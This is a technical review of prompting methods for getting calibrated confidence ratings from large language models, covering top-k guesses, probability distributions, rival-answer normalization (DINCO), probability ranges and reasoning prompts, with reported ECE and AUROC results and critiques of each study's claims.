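Asking for a solution and a confidence rating in one prompt saves a second request, but the two tasks might interfere with each other. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for signs of interference in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They used one prompt that asked only for a solution, one that asked only for a confidence rating, and one that asked for both.

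For the rating-only and joint prompts, they took the average activation in high-confidence cases and subtracted the average in low-confidence cases. The result is a direction, $v_{\text{conf}}$, along which activations move as stated confidence rises. A direction for accuracy, $v_{\text{acc}}$, came from comparing questions the model usually got right with those it usually got wrong. They then measured the angle between the two:

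$$\cos\theta=\frac{v_{\text{conf}}\cdot v_{\text{acc}}}{\lVert v_{\text{conf}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{acc}}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the value reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt. With the joint prompt, it was negative throughout the model and reached −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model may treat signs of its own effort as signs of confidence, which would raise its ratings on the hardest problems.

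The name is stronger than the experiment supports. The joint prompt asks for the rating first and the solution second, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Reasoning about the solution therefore can't have contaminated the rating, although the instruction to solve the problem might have affected it. Miao and Ungar don't compare the calibration of the ratings that the two prompts produce, so their result justifies testing separate requests but doesn't show that they give better ratings.

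More commonly, the model answers first and then gives its confidence. Tian and colleagues compared two versions of this arrangement, one in which the model gives its confidence in the same reply and one in which it does so in a second turn.

### The same answer from the model and from the user

When a model rates an answer it has just given, the prompt usually identifies the answer as the model's own, because chat software labels each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the assistant (the model). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether this label affects the rating. The model rated an answer that appeared in the assistant's turn in one version of the prompt and in the user's message in the other.

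The main test used six open models and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It used all four options for each question in both versions, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and many of the answers presented as a model's own were not ones it would have chosen. To measure confidence, the experimenters either asked whether the answer was correct and read the probability of the token "true", asked for a percentage, or offered seven labels from "very low" to "very high", with values spaced evenly from 0 to 1.

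The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

| Questions | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without answer options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

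The effect varied greatly between models. On MMLU, the labels made a difference of 46 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 but only 2.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The direction is perhaps surprising, because language models are known for agreeing with their users, which should favor the user's answers. The paper's explanation is that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer.

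Presenting answers as the user's also improved calibration on MMLU. It lowered the average ECE by 0.10 with the probability of "true", 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with labels. Any drop in confidence would have produced much of this improvement, however, because the ratings of the four options added up to far more than 100%. The main results don't include AUROC, which would show whether presenting answers as the user's also improves the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. It might, because a large group of wrong answers received close to 0% when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

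### Moving the rating to a fresh conversation

These results suggest that asking for the rating in a new conversation, as the self-probing prompt of Xiong and colleagues does, can reduce overconfidence. But a new conversation doesn't hide where the answer came from if the prompt identifies it as the model's own. The ten-class prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* labels the answer "Your previous answer", and Kale's later prompt begins with a statement that the model answered the problem.

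The own-answer experiment can't show whether the label or the position matters more, because both changed together. The prompt used "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's message. Until someone tests the two separately, the cautious choice is to change both by putting the answer in the user's message and calling it a proposed answer.

A fresh conversation also removes the model's reasoning unless the prompt copies it over. The rating then estimates $P(c=1\mid x,\hat y)$ instead of $p_{\text{answer}}$. Removing the reasoning could make the rating worse if the reasoning contains a visible mistake, or better if it argues persuasively for a wrong answer. Moving the answer can also affect token confidence, which Kim and Kang found changes with the text before the answer.

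Lower confidence isn't always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an expected calibration error of only about 0.08 on trivia, so an 11-point drop in confidence, like GPT-5.2's with percentages, could leave it underconfident.

A separate request may still measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence in a separate step. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted this decision with how well it predicted correctness:

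$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across four models without extended reasoning and two sets of questions, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 for ratings on a ten-label scale and was usually close to zero for token confidence. Token confidence also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels.

A positive $\Delta$ could arise even if the ratings reflect only evidence about the answer, because a model that withholds every answer it rates below some cutoff will have ratings that predict its decisions very well. To check this, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token confidence could account for. What remained still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness little better than chance. A rating of 90% may therefore partly reflect the model's tendency to give the answer rather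 than withhold it, even when the rating is requested separately.

### Whether the rating depends on the answer

A rating given after an answer is useful only if a different answer would have received a different rating. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether ratings depend on the answer in two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected up to 30 answers from the model for each trivia question and used the four options for each multiple-choice question. They then compared how the model's probabilities for each possible rating differed between answers to the same question.

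Seo and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. They found that most values were close to 0 and concluded that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

Their cutoff for "similar", a divergence of 0.1, is loose. Suppose a model rates one answer 9 out of 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 out of 9 with probability 0.1, and gives another answer the same two ratings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Its expected confidence is 90% for the first answer and 60% for the second, yet the divergence is only 0.06. Some of the trivia answers may also have been different wordings of the same claim, which should get the same rating.

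Other results do support the conclusion. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless filler, Llama and a Mistral model still gave high ratings. The excessive totals for competing options in the own-answer experiment also support it. A rating that doesn't depend on the answer can at best estimate $p_{\text{question}}$, even if the model gives it after answering. This would explain why the open models in Kale's study gained so little from rating their answers afterwards.

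Telling a model to consider its answer doesn't solve the problem. Seo and colleagues added this instruction for three models on three datasets. On trivia, it lowered Llama's ECE from 0.169 to 0.121, but Gemma's fell only from 0.219 to 0.214. With the instruction, AUROC stayed at or below 0.60 for every model and dataset. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question raised AUROC to between 0.75 and 0.77 on trivia, so these models could learn to use the answer.

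The models in these tests have seven to nine billion parameters, and newer ones may behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's improvement on mathematics, from 0.50 to 0.79, suggests that its later ratings depended at least partly on its answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after the answer accounted for about 75% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 20% for activations just before it. This is compatible with the results of Seo and colleagues if ratings form after the answer but depend more on the question than on the answer.

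### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* looked inside two models with three billion parameters for the source of high ratings. Its measure was the model's preference for high numbers over low ones just before it writes a rating:

$$D=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\in H}\ell_c-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\in L}\ell_c$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the raw score behind the probability of the first token of number $c$. $H$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and $L$ contains six from 0 to 30. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the right one, and kept the cases where $D$ fell sharply. They then traced which components of the model accounted for the fall.

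They repeated the search under three other wordings of the confidence question, using Qwen2.5-3B and PopQA.

| Confidence question | Average change in $D$ | Top ten components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

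The model has about 600 such components, so two random sets of ten would rarely share even one. The overlap is good evidence that the components aren't specific to one wording, at least in this model and on these questions. The average change in $D$ still varied threefold with the wording.

A further check replaced the model's answer with other answers as well as the correct one. When asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had said "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". Other replacements were "political leader" (a near-synonym), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (unrelated). Over many questions, the correct answers lowered $D$ by 8.50, the plausible wrong ones by 7.71 and the unrelated ones by 8.68. The model's confidence fell when its own answer was replaced, whether or not the replacement was correct.

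So the ratings here depended on the answer, but not on its correctness. The replacement answers all appeared in the assistant's turn, so labeling an answer as the model's own was not enough to keep confidence high. These cases are not typical, because the researchers had selected them for a large drop in confidence when the right answer was substituted.

For someone with answers marked right or wrong, Platt scaling is an easier way to lower inflated ratings than adjusting the components. It fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to accuracy. In the four comparisons the paper reports, Platt scaling reached an ECE between 0.008 and 0.036. The best internal adjustments did worse each time, with an ECE between 0.018 and 0.103.

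## Asking for several candidate answers or a spread of probability

The prompts described so far mostly ask a model to rate one answer. A rating of 95% for St. Louis may be so high partly because the request doesn't prompt the model to consider Chicago. Similarly, people who have settled on an answer tend to look for reasons it is right. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias in their judgments more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did. Tian and colleagues applied this idea to language models by asking for several guesses.

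One top-k prompt begins "Provide your 4 best guesses and the probability that each is correct", then gives a labeled line for each guess and each probability. Asked which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, for example, a model might give St. Louis 0.80, Chicago 0.35, London 0.10 and Paris 0.05. A program then keeps only the most likely guess, St. Louis at 80%, so the other guesses matter only if writing them down changes the probability given to St. Louis.

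The four probabilities in this reply add up to 1.30, although only one city hosted the Games. The prompt doesn't forbid this, so a model can take Chicago seriously and still leave St. Louis at 95%. (Asking for several weighted estimates of a single probability is a different technique, which *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) calls multi-estimate elicitation.)

### One guess and four guesses in 2023

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. They measured calibration error and selective accuracy (one minus AURC, so higher is better). The table shows each score with one guess and then with four.

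| Model | TriviaQA error | SciQ error | TruthfulQA error | TriviaQA selective accuracy | SciQ selective accuracy | TruthfulQA selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 → 0.054 | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.389 → 0.203 | 0.879 → 0.896 | 0.744 → 0.763 | 0.545 → 0.455 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 → 0.041 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.350 → 0.198 | 0.937 → 0.959 | 0.843 → 0.815 | 0.622 → 0.619 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 → 0.075 | 0.265 → 0.151 | 0.440 → 0.372 | 0.839 → 0.814 | 0.663 → 0.667 | 0.411 → 0.377 |
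| Claude 2 | 0.072 → 0.072 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.345 → 0.274 | 0.903 → 0.890 | 0.776 → 0.711 | 0.573 → 0.473 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.071 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.231 | 0.793 → 0.816 | 0.648 → 0.648 | 0.502 → 0.465 |

Asking for four guesses improved calibration for every model on SciQ and TruthfulQA, often by a lot. On TriviaQA the error was already small, and four guesses made it slightly worse for GPT-4 and Claude 1. But selective accuracy rose in only five of the 15 comparisons and fell in nine, including all five on TruthfulQA. Some of those falls may come from worse answers rather than worse ranking, because a model that lists four guesses may put a different one first. The tables don't report accuracy, so readers can't separate the two causes.

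Much of the calibration gain probably came from lower confidence alone. With temperature scaling, GPT-3.5's error on SciQ was 0.084 for one guess and 0.051 for four, so this simple correction to the single guess would have achieved most of the improvement. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the scaled Brier score worsened from 0.165 to 0.185 with four guesses. Unlike the top-k prompt, though, temperature scaling requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

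The paper's reported calibration errors are probably averages of unsquared gaps, although the paper defines them using squared gaps, which would make them hard to compare with ordinary ECE. An average of squared gaps can't exceed the Brier score for the same answers, yet one scaled result for Claude 1 has an error of 0.358 and a Brier score of 0.340.

### The other prompts in the same experiment

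Tian and colleagues tried more variants on GPT-3.5. Some asked for the probability in a second turn, after the model had given its guesses. Others asked for a phrase instead of a number, chosen from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers assigned each phrase a probability, either taken from a survey of 123 people or fitted to GPT-3.5's accuracy on separate questions. The table shows the calibration error of each prompt.

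| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, probability in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, probability in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Written reasoning and one guess, probability in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Two guesses, same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Two guesses, second turn | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |
| Four guesses, same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
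| Four guesses, second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Phrase with survey value | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase with fitted value | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Asking for the probability in a second turn hurt calibration on SciQ and TruthfulQA, regardless of how many guesses the model gave. With one guess, the two-turn prompt that included written reasoning did slightly better than the one without it, but worse than asking for a guess and a probability together. Two other arrangements, including one that placed the reasoning just before the probability, brought no noticeable improvement.

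Phrases with fitted values had the lowest error on TruthfulQA and matched the error from asking for four guesses on SciQ. But their selective accuracy on SciQ was only 0.674, compared with 0.763 for four guesses. Fitting the values corrected the level of confidence but did not make the phrases more useful for identifying right answers.

### Top-k prompts on other models

Xiong and colleagues also compared top-k with their bare numeric request. Averaged over five datasets, it lowered ECE and raised AUROC, and it did so more than a prompt that had the model rate each step of its reasoning. (They also built a method called Pair-Rank, which combines several top-k lists.)

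Newer results are mixed. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, used a top-k prompt with ten guesses as a baseline on TriviaQA. Compared with a separate request for a percentage, the prompt reduced ECE for Llama 3.2 3B (0.226 to 0.146) and Gemma 3 4B (0.311 to 0.254), but raised it for Qwen3 8B (0.310 to 0.341) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.364 to 0.538). AUROC fell for every model except Gemma, including from 0.791 to 0.604 for Qwen3 8B. Ten guesses is a lot for a small model, so a shorter list might have done less harm.

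Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, report that top-k prompts can make stated confidence more reliable for newer models. There was plenty of room for improvement. When asked for one answer and one number on SimpleQA, the hard factual benchmark, all twelve of their models had an ECE between 49% and 84%. Their score, the Behavioral Alignment Score, averages the points earned under every confidence target from 0 to 1, using the penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. For an answer with stated confidence $s$, the average comes to

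$$U=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the answer is right}\\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A top-k prompt can improve a model's score just by lowering its confidence. Suppose the prompt moves a model from 95% to 75% on every answer. Each right answer scores 0.20 less, but each wrong one loses 0.64 instead of 2.05. The total score rises if more than about one answer in eight is wrong.

### Probabilities that must sum to one

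A stricter prompt requires the candidates' confidences to sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, called the result a verbalized probability distribution. For open questions, their prompt tells the model to reason step by step, propose fewer than five answers, always include "None of the above", and assign a confidence to each. A reply to the Olympics question might be St. Louis 0.70, Chicago 0.22 and none of the above 0.08. On multiple-choice questions, the model spreads its confidence over the options provided.

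They compared this prompt with one that asked for a single answer and its confidence, and with a top-k prompt that asked for two guesses. All three asked for written reasoning, so the single-answer baseline was more than a bare request for a number. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

| Questions | ECE, one answer | ECE, two guesses | ECE, distribution | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, two guesses | AUROC, distribution |
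|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.679 | 0.822 | 0.812 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.715 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| MedXpertQA (harder medicine) | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.551 | 0.583 | 0.656 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.170 | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.772 |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis) | 0.263 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.629 | 0.654 | 0.663 |

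The distribution had the lowest ECE on every test except MedQA, where GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and had little overconfidence to correct. Spreading probability over rival answers can make a model underconfident on easy questions, which may explain why the ECE of the medical model Baichuan-M2 on MedQA rose from 0.043 to 0.148. Discrimination also improved, but GPT-4.1 got most of that benefit from naming just one rival answer. MedXpertQA was the only test on which the full distribution raised GPT-4.1's AUROC by more than 0.02 compared with asking for two guesses.

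A further test on MMLU-Pro helps separate the effect of listing rival answers from the effect of requiring a fixed total. Qwen3 4B had an ECE of 0.230 when asked for two guesses, 0.233 for four, and 0.216 for as many guesses as there were options. When asked for a distribution, its ECE was 0.091. The last two prompts both cover every option, so the required total seems to account for most of the improvement. AUROC was only slightly higher with the distribution, at 0.773 against 0.749.

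In one example, Qwen3 4B chose the same answer to a question about advertising rules with all three prompts. It gave that answer 98% when asked for one answer and 95% when asked for two, with 35% for the second. When asked for a distribution, it first gave the same answer 60%, calculated that the probabilities for all the options added up to 115%, and cut those of the five least likely options until the total was 100%. This correction left the top answer at 60%, but the requirement that the probabilities add up to 100% may have kept that initial figure low.

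The distribution prompt also led Qwen3 4B to write 44% to 55% more text than the single-answer prompt, so extra reasoning might explain the gain. Wang, Ma and Liu therefore tried a longer single-answer prompt that told models to consider alternatives and list their uncertainties. They concluded that it didn't help, but their HotpotQA results are mixed. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.301 with the long prompt and 0.290 with the short one, while Qwen3 4B's fell from 0.647 with the short prompt to 0.455 with the long one, more than half of the way to the distribution prompt's 0.322. A small model can apparently get much of the benefit from being told to consider alternatives.

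### Questions with no natural rivals, and lists without the right answer

These prompts work poorly for mathematics, because a derivation usually leads to one result and leaves no plausible second answer. On the competition problems of OlympiadBench, asking Qwen3 4B for a distribution instead of a single answer lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305, and lowered its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. Asking for two guesses lowered accuracy to 68.4% but raised AUROC to 0.774. Further training largely repaired the distribution's results, so the model was able to learn the format.

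Open questions pose a different problem because the right answer may not be among the candidates the model lists. The 1904 Olympics were held in St. Louis, so if a model lists only Chicago, London and Paris, their probabilities should total 0. The model can assign the remaining probability to "none of the above", but only if it suspects that an answer is missing. On HotpotQA, Qwen3 4B was right only a third of the time and had an ECE of 0.322, which suggests that it seldom assigned enough probability to that option.

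Making confidences sum to 1 can harm calibration when all the candidate answers may be wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained models to give three answers with confidences. On a very hard set of HotpotQA questions, the model's confidence in its top answer was less well calibrated than that of a model trained to give only one answer. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to make its confidences sum to 1, even when all three answers were likely to be wrong.

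Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the list of answers is complete. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's text, across four models and four dataset settings. No method was best in every case. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, and using the candidates helped most clearly when the question supplied them.

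### Rivals rated in separate requests

Requiring probabilities to add up to a fixed total can correct a contradiction between a model's answers, but it can also hide one. If a model would accept both St. Louis and Chicago when asked about each alone, that is a sign that it lacks the knowledge to answer. A prompt that shows both answers together can hide this sign, because the model can adjust its probabilities to fit the total. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore have the model rate each candidate in a separate request. They call their method Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO). A distractor is a rival answer that the model generates itself.

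The model first gives its main answer and then produces several rivals. It rates the main answer and each rival separately, without seeing the others. The program divides the main answer's confidence $c_0$ by the total:

$$c_{\text{norm}}=\frac{c_0}{\max\bigl(1,\;c_0+\sum_j w_j c_j\bigr)}$$

Here $c_j$ is the confidence in rival $j$. The weight $w_j$ comes from a small separate model that classifies whether two statements agree or contradict each other. If "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois" both appear, each gets a weight of about half. "St. Louis, Missouri" gets a weight of almost zero because it doesn't contradict the main answer.

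If the model gives 90% to St. Louis and 80% to Chicago, the normalized confidence in St. Louis is 0.90/1.70, or 53%. If Chicago had received only 5%, the total would be below 100%, and St. Louis would keep its 90%. The last step averages the normalized confidence with self-consistency, so if 65% of repeated answers were St. Louis, the final estimate in the first case would be 59%.

The totals can far exceed 100%. When asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït had served as Mufti of Tunisia, GPT-4.1 answered two, with 100% confidence. It then gave each of the other whole numbers from one to ten either 80% or 100%, so its confidence in "two" fell to 10% after normalization. The correct answer was three. Normalization can also lower confidence in a good answer. When asked what Carla kept in her cello case in *The Living Daylights*, Qwen3 8B said a gun, which is close to the reference answer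 of a machine gun. But it also gave full confidence to a bomb and a stash of drugs, and its confidence in the gun fell from 100% to 17%.

On TriviaQA, normalization improved written percentages for all four of the smaller models in the main test. Qwen3 8B's ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.232 and its AUROC rose from 0.791 to 0.870. The answer was the same in both cases, so the gain can't have come from better answers. Averaging with self-consistency lowered ECE further, to 0.117, though AUROC fell to 0.857.

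These results come from a method that uses the model's token probabilities to find rival answers. For services that return only text, another version takes the rival answers from a top-k list and ignores the list's probabilities. The table compares this version with other methods for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k prompt with ten guesses | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| Self-consistency over ten samples | 0.220 | 0.750 |
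| Normalized confidence, text only | 0.213 | 0.607 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 |
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 |

With text alone, DINCO was better calibrated than self-consistency but much worse at ranking answers. Self-consistency, which here means asking the same question ten times, is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know which answers to check.

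The method also depends on the quality of the rivals. While rating a claim about an actress's role in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*, a model produced rivals such as "Chandni Chowk to Canada" and gave them 0%. Implausible rivals like these add nothing to the total, so they do not reduce overconfidence. Repeated rivals add too much to the total unless they are given less weight. When the ratings came from token probabilities, removing the weights that discount repeats raised the ECE of Qwen3 8B's normalized confidence from 0.171 to 0.358.

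### Lower and upper probabilities

Even a well-calibrated 50% can reflect either known odds or ignorance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads 50%, and someone who knows nothing about two teams may give each a 50% chance of winning. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, separate these cases by asking for a range of probabilities.

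Their prompt requests two numbers for each candidate answer, the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible one. The lower numbers must not total more than 1, and a program repeats the request if they do. A model might give St. Louis 0.50 to 0.85 and Chicago 0.10 to 0.40. The width of the St. Louis range, 0.35, measures the model's uncertainty about that answer's probability. For the question as a whole, the measure is 1 minus the sum of the lower numbers, here 0.40. For a fair coin, each side would get 0.50 to 0.50, and both measures would be zero.

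An artificial task tested whether models use the ranges in this way. GPT-5 mini had to work out a rule for transforming words from examples in which some letters had randomly become lower case. With 80 examples, more random lower-casing raised the uncertainty implied by a single confidence number but barely changed the width of the range. In a second test, the randomness stayed fixed while the number of examples grew. As the model made fewer errors, its ranges narrowed, but the uncertainty implied by the single number stayed high.

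On real questions the advantage was smaller. The table shows how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones on 200 questions per dataset, with five repetitions. The last two datasets contain open questions that each have only one accepted answer.

| Model and questions | AUROC, one number | AUROC, top guess of four | AUROC, width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 |
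| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 |

For GPT-5, the differences are about as large as the variation between repetitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.04 to 0.05 higher than when asked for a single number. In the same comparison, DINCO had the worst average rank of ten methods, with AUROC between 0.52 and 0.71. The version tested estimated its ratings from a handful of samples, which may have made them too coarse to rank answers well. Still, this suggests that DINCO's good results depend on how one obtains the ratings.

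These tests can't show whether the ranges are calibrated, because a width is not a probability of being wrong. Width alone can also mislead, since an answer with a range of 0.50 to 0.50 would rank as the most reliable even though it is wrong half the time. For questions with several valid answers, Yang, Muandet and colleagues therefore multiplied the width by a second measure. They asked the model what it would pay for a bet on each answer that returned one dollar if the answer was correct, with the prices totaling one dollar, and calculated how evenly the prices were spread. The product separated right answers from wrong ones better than the baselines did.

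Another prompt is meant to handle cases where the correct answer isn't among the candidates. It has the model rate how plausible each candidate is, and how plausible it is that some unlisted answer is correct. These scores don't have to sum to 1, so a model can rate an unlisted answer as plausible without lowering its other scores. On the two sets of open questions, where this should help most, GPT-5's AUROC was 0.723 and 0.743, slightly lower than when it was asked for a single number.

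## Asking for reasoning and checks before the number

A top-k prompt gets a model to consider rival answers by making it write them down. Other prompts have the model work through the problem, or check its work, before it gives a number. The extra text is meant to expose a weak step or a missing fact so that the number reflects it.

### Reasoning, step ratings and self-probing

Chain of thought means having a model write out its reasoning before its answer. Xiong and colleagues made it into a confidence prompt by adding the instruction to "analyze step by step" to their bare numeric request. Writing out the reasoning may raise accuracy, which brings it closer to the model's overly high confidence. It may also help the model judge which answers are right, and only this makes the confidence itself more informative.

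Their multi-step prompt asks for a confidence $C_i$ in each of $n$ steps, and a program multiplies them:

$$C=\prod_{i=1}^{n}C_i$$

If a model gives each of ten steps a 95% chance of being right, the product is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This is the chance that the whole chain is right, provided each number is the chance that a step is right when all the earlier ones are. But the product depends on how finely the model divides its work. The same solution written as five steps at 95% gets 77%. Multiplying also doesn't reduce the overconfidence of a model that gives every step 100%.

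Self-probing is based on the observation that people notice mistakes in other people's work more easily than in their own. The model answers a question in one conversation. In a second conversation, it receives the question with that answer labeled a "possible answer", along with instructions to analyze the answer briefly and rate how likely it is to be correct. Any gain could come from the instruction to analyze the answer, from no longer presenting the answer as the model's own, or from both.

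### The five-prompt comparison

Xiong and colleagues compared these three prompts with top-k and the bare numeric request on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, across five datasets. No prompt was best in every case. Self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4, while top-k did best on GPT-3.5. The gains were smaller on GPT-4, and discrimination stayed close to chance.

Their results for GPT-3.5 show what chain of thought did.

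| Questions | ECE, number only | ECE, chain of thought | AUROC, number only | AUROC, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.660 | 0.101 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Dates | 0.470 | 0.234 | 0.570 | 0.574 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 0.260 | 0.220 | 0.528 | 0.598 |
| Professional law | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.505 | 0.522 |
| Business ethics | 0.234 | 0.300 | 0.552 | 0.560 |

Average ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.25, but average AUROC stayed at about 0.56. ECE fell by far the most in mathematics, where written working helps a model reach the right answer. It changed little in law, and calibration got worse in business ethics.

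The clearest case is GPT-4, which answered 93.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly with chain of thought and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was therefore 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, down from 0.31 with the bare numeric request. The ECE fell because accuracy rose, but the AUROC must have dropped from 0.81 to 0.50, since identical confidences give no information about which answers are wrong.

Those models are now old, but newer comparisons of prompts have also found uneven results. Two used models that answer questions about images. In *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), chain of thought cut the ECE of Qwen2-VL-7B on one benchmark from 16.8% to 7.0%, but made MiniCPM-V-2.6 worse. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports little or no benefit from chain of thought for models with seven or eight billion parameters. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026),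 models judged whether one variable directly causes another. Chain of thought lowered a small Gemma model's ECE on three datasets without consistently improving its AUROC, the same pattern Xiong and colleagues found.

### Facts first, then reflection

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more elaborate prompt in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*. The model first lists the facts needed to answer the question, then gives their sources, reasons over the facts, and finally answers. The design draws on research on anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first information that comes to mind. If the question is which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, a model might list both the original choice of Chicago and the World's Fair in St. Louis before it names a city.

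On questions testing reasoning and general knowledge, the method lowered GPT-3's ECE from 30.3% to 22.8%. Leaving out the sources gave an ECE of 28.4%, leaving out the reflection gave 29.5%, and leaving out both gave 26.4%. Asking for sources therefore seems to have helped only when the model also reflected on what it had written.

These figures average two estimates based on token probabilities, one from the words of the answer and one from the model's reply when asked whether the answer is true, so they don't measure stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues had dropped stated confidence from the main comparison because it was the worst calibrated of the three measures in their first test, with an ECE of 42.7%. They do show that Fact-and-Reflection produced lower and more varied stated confidences than chain of thought, though still too high. Three open models with 13 billion parameters also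 improved, by 4 to 8 points, but this was again measured with token confidence.

With the prompt, GPT-3 added a reservation, such as a remark that the evidence was insufficient, to 8.8% of its answers, compared with 3.9% under chain of thought. Only 25% of the answers with reservations were right, compared with 67% of those without. Under chain of thought, the figures were 60% and 70%.

Reservations therefore look like a useful warning, but part of the difference may come from how the answers were marked. In one published example, the reply says only that the question can't be answered on current evidence, and a strict comparison with the correct answer marks such a reply wrong. The shares also imply an overall accuracy of about 63% with Fact-and-Reflection and 70% with chain of thought, so the extra caution may have led to fewer right answers. The earlier hedging experiments also showed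 that the method can sharply lower faithfulness.

### Instructions to check and to doubt

A prompt can also include a step where the model looks for mistakes in its own judgment. In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025) had models rate the quality of chatbot conversations. For each possible rating, the model wrote an initial assessment, looked for errors or oversights in it, wrote a final assessment and gave the probability that the rating was correct.

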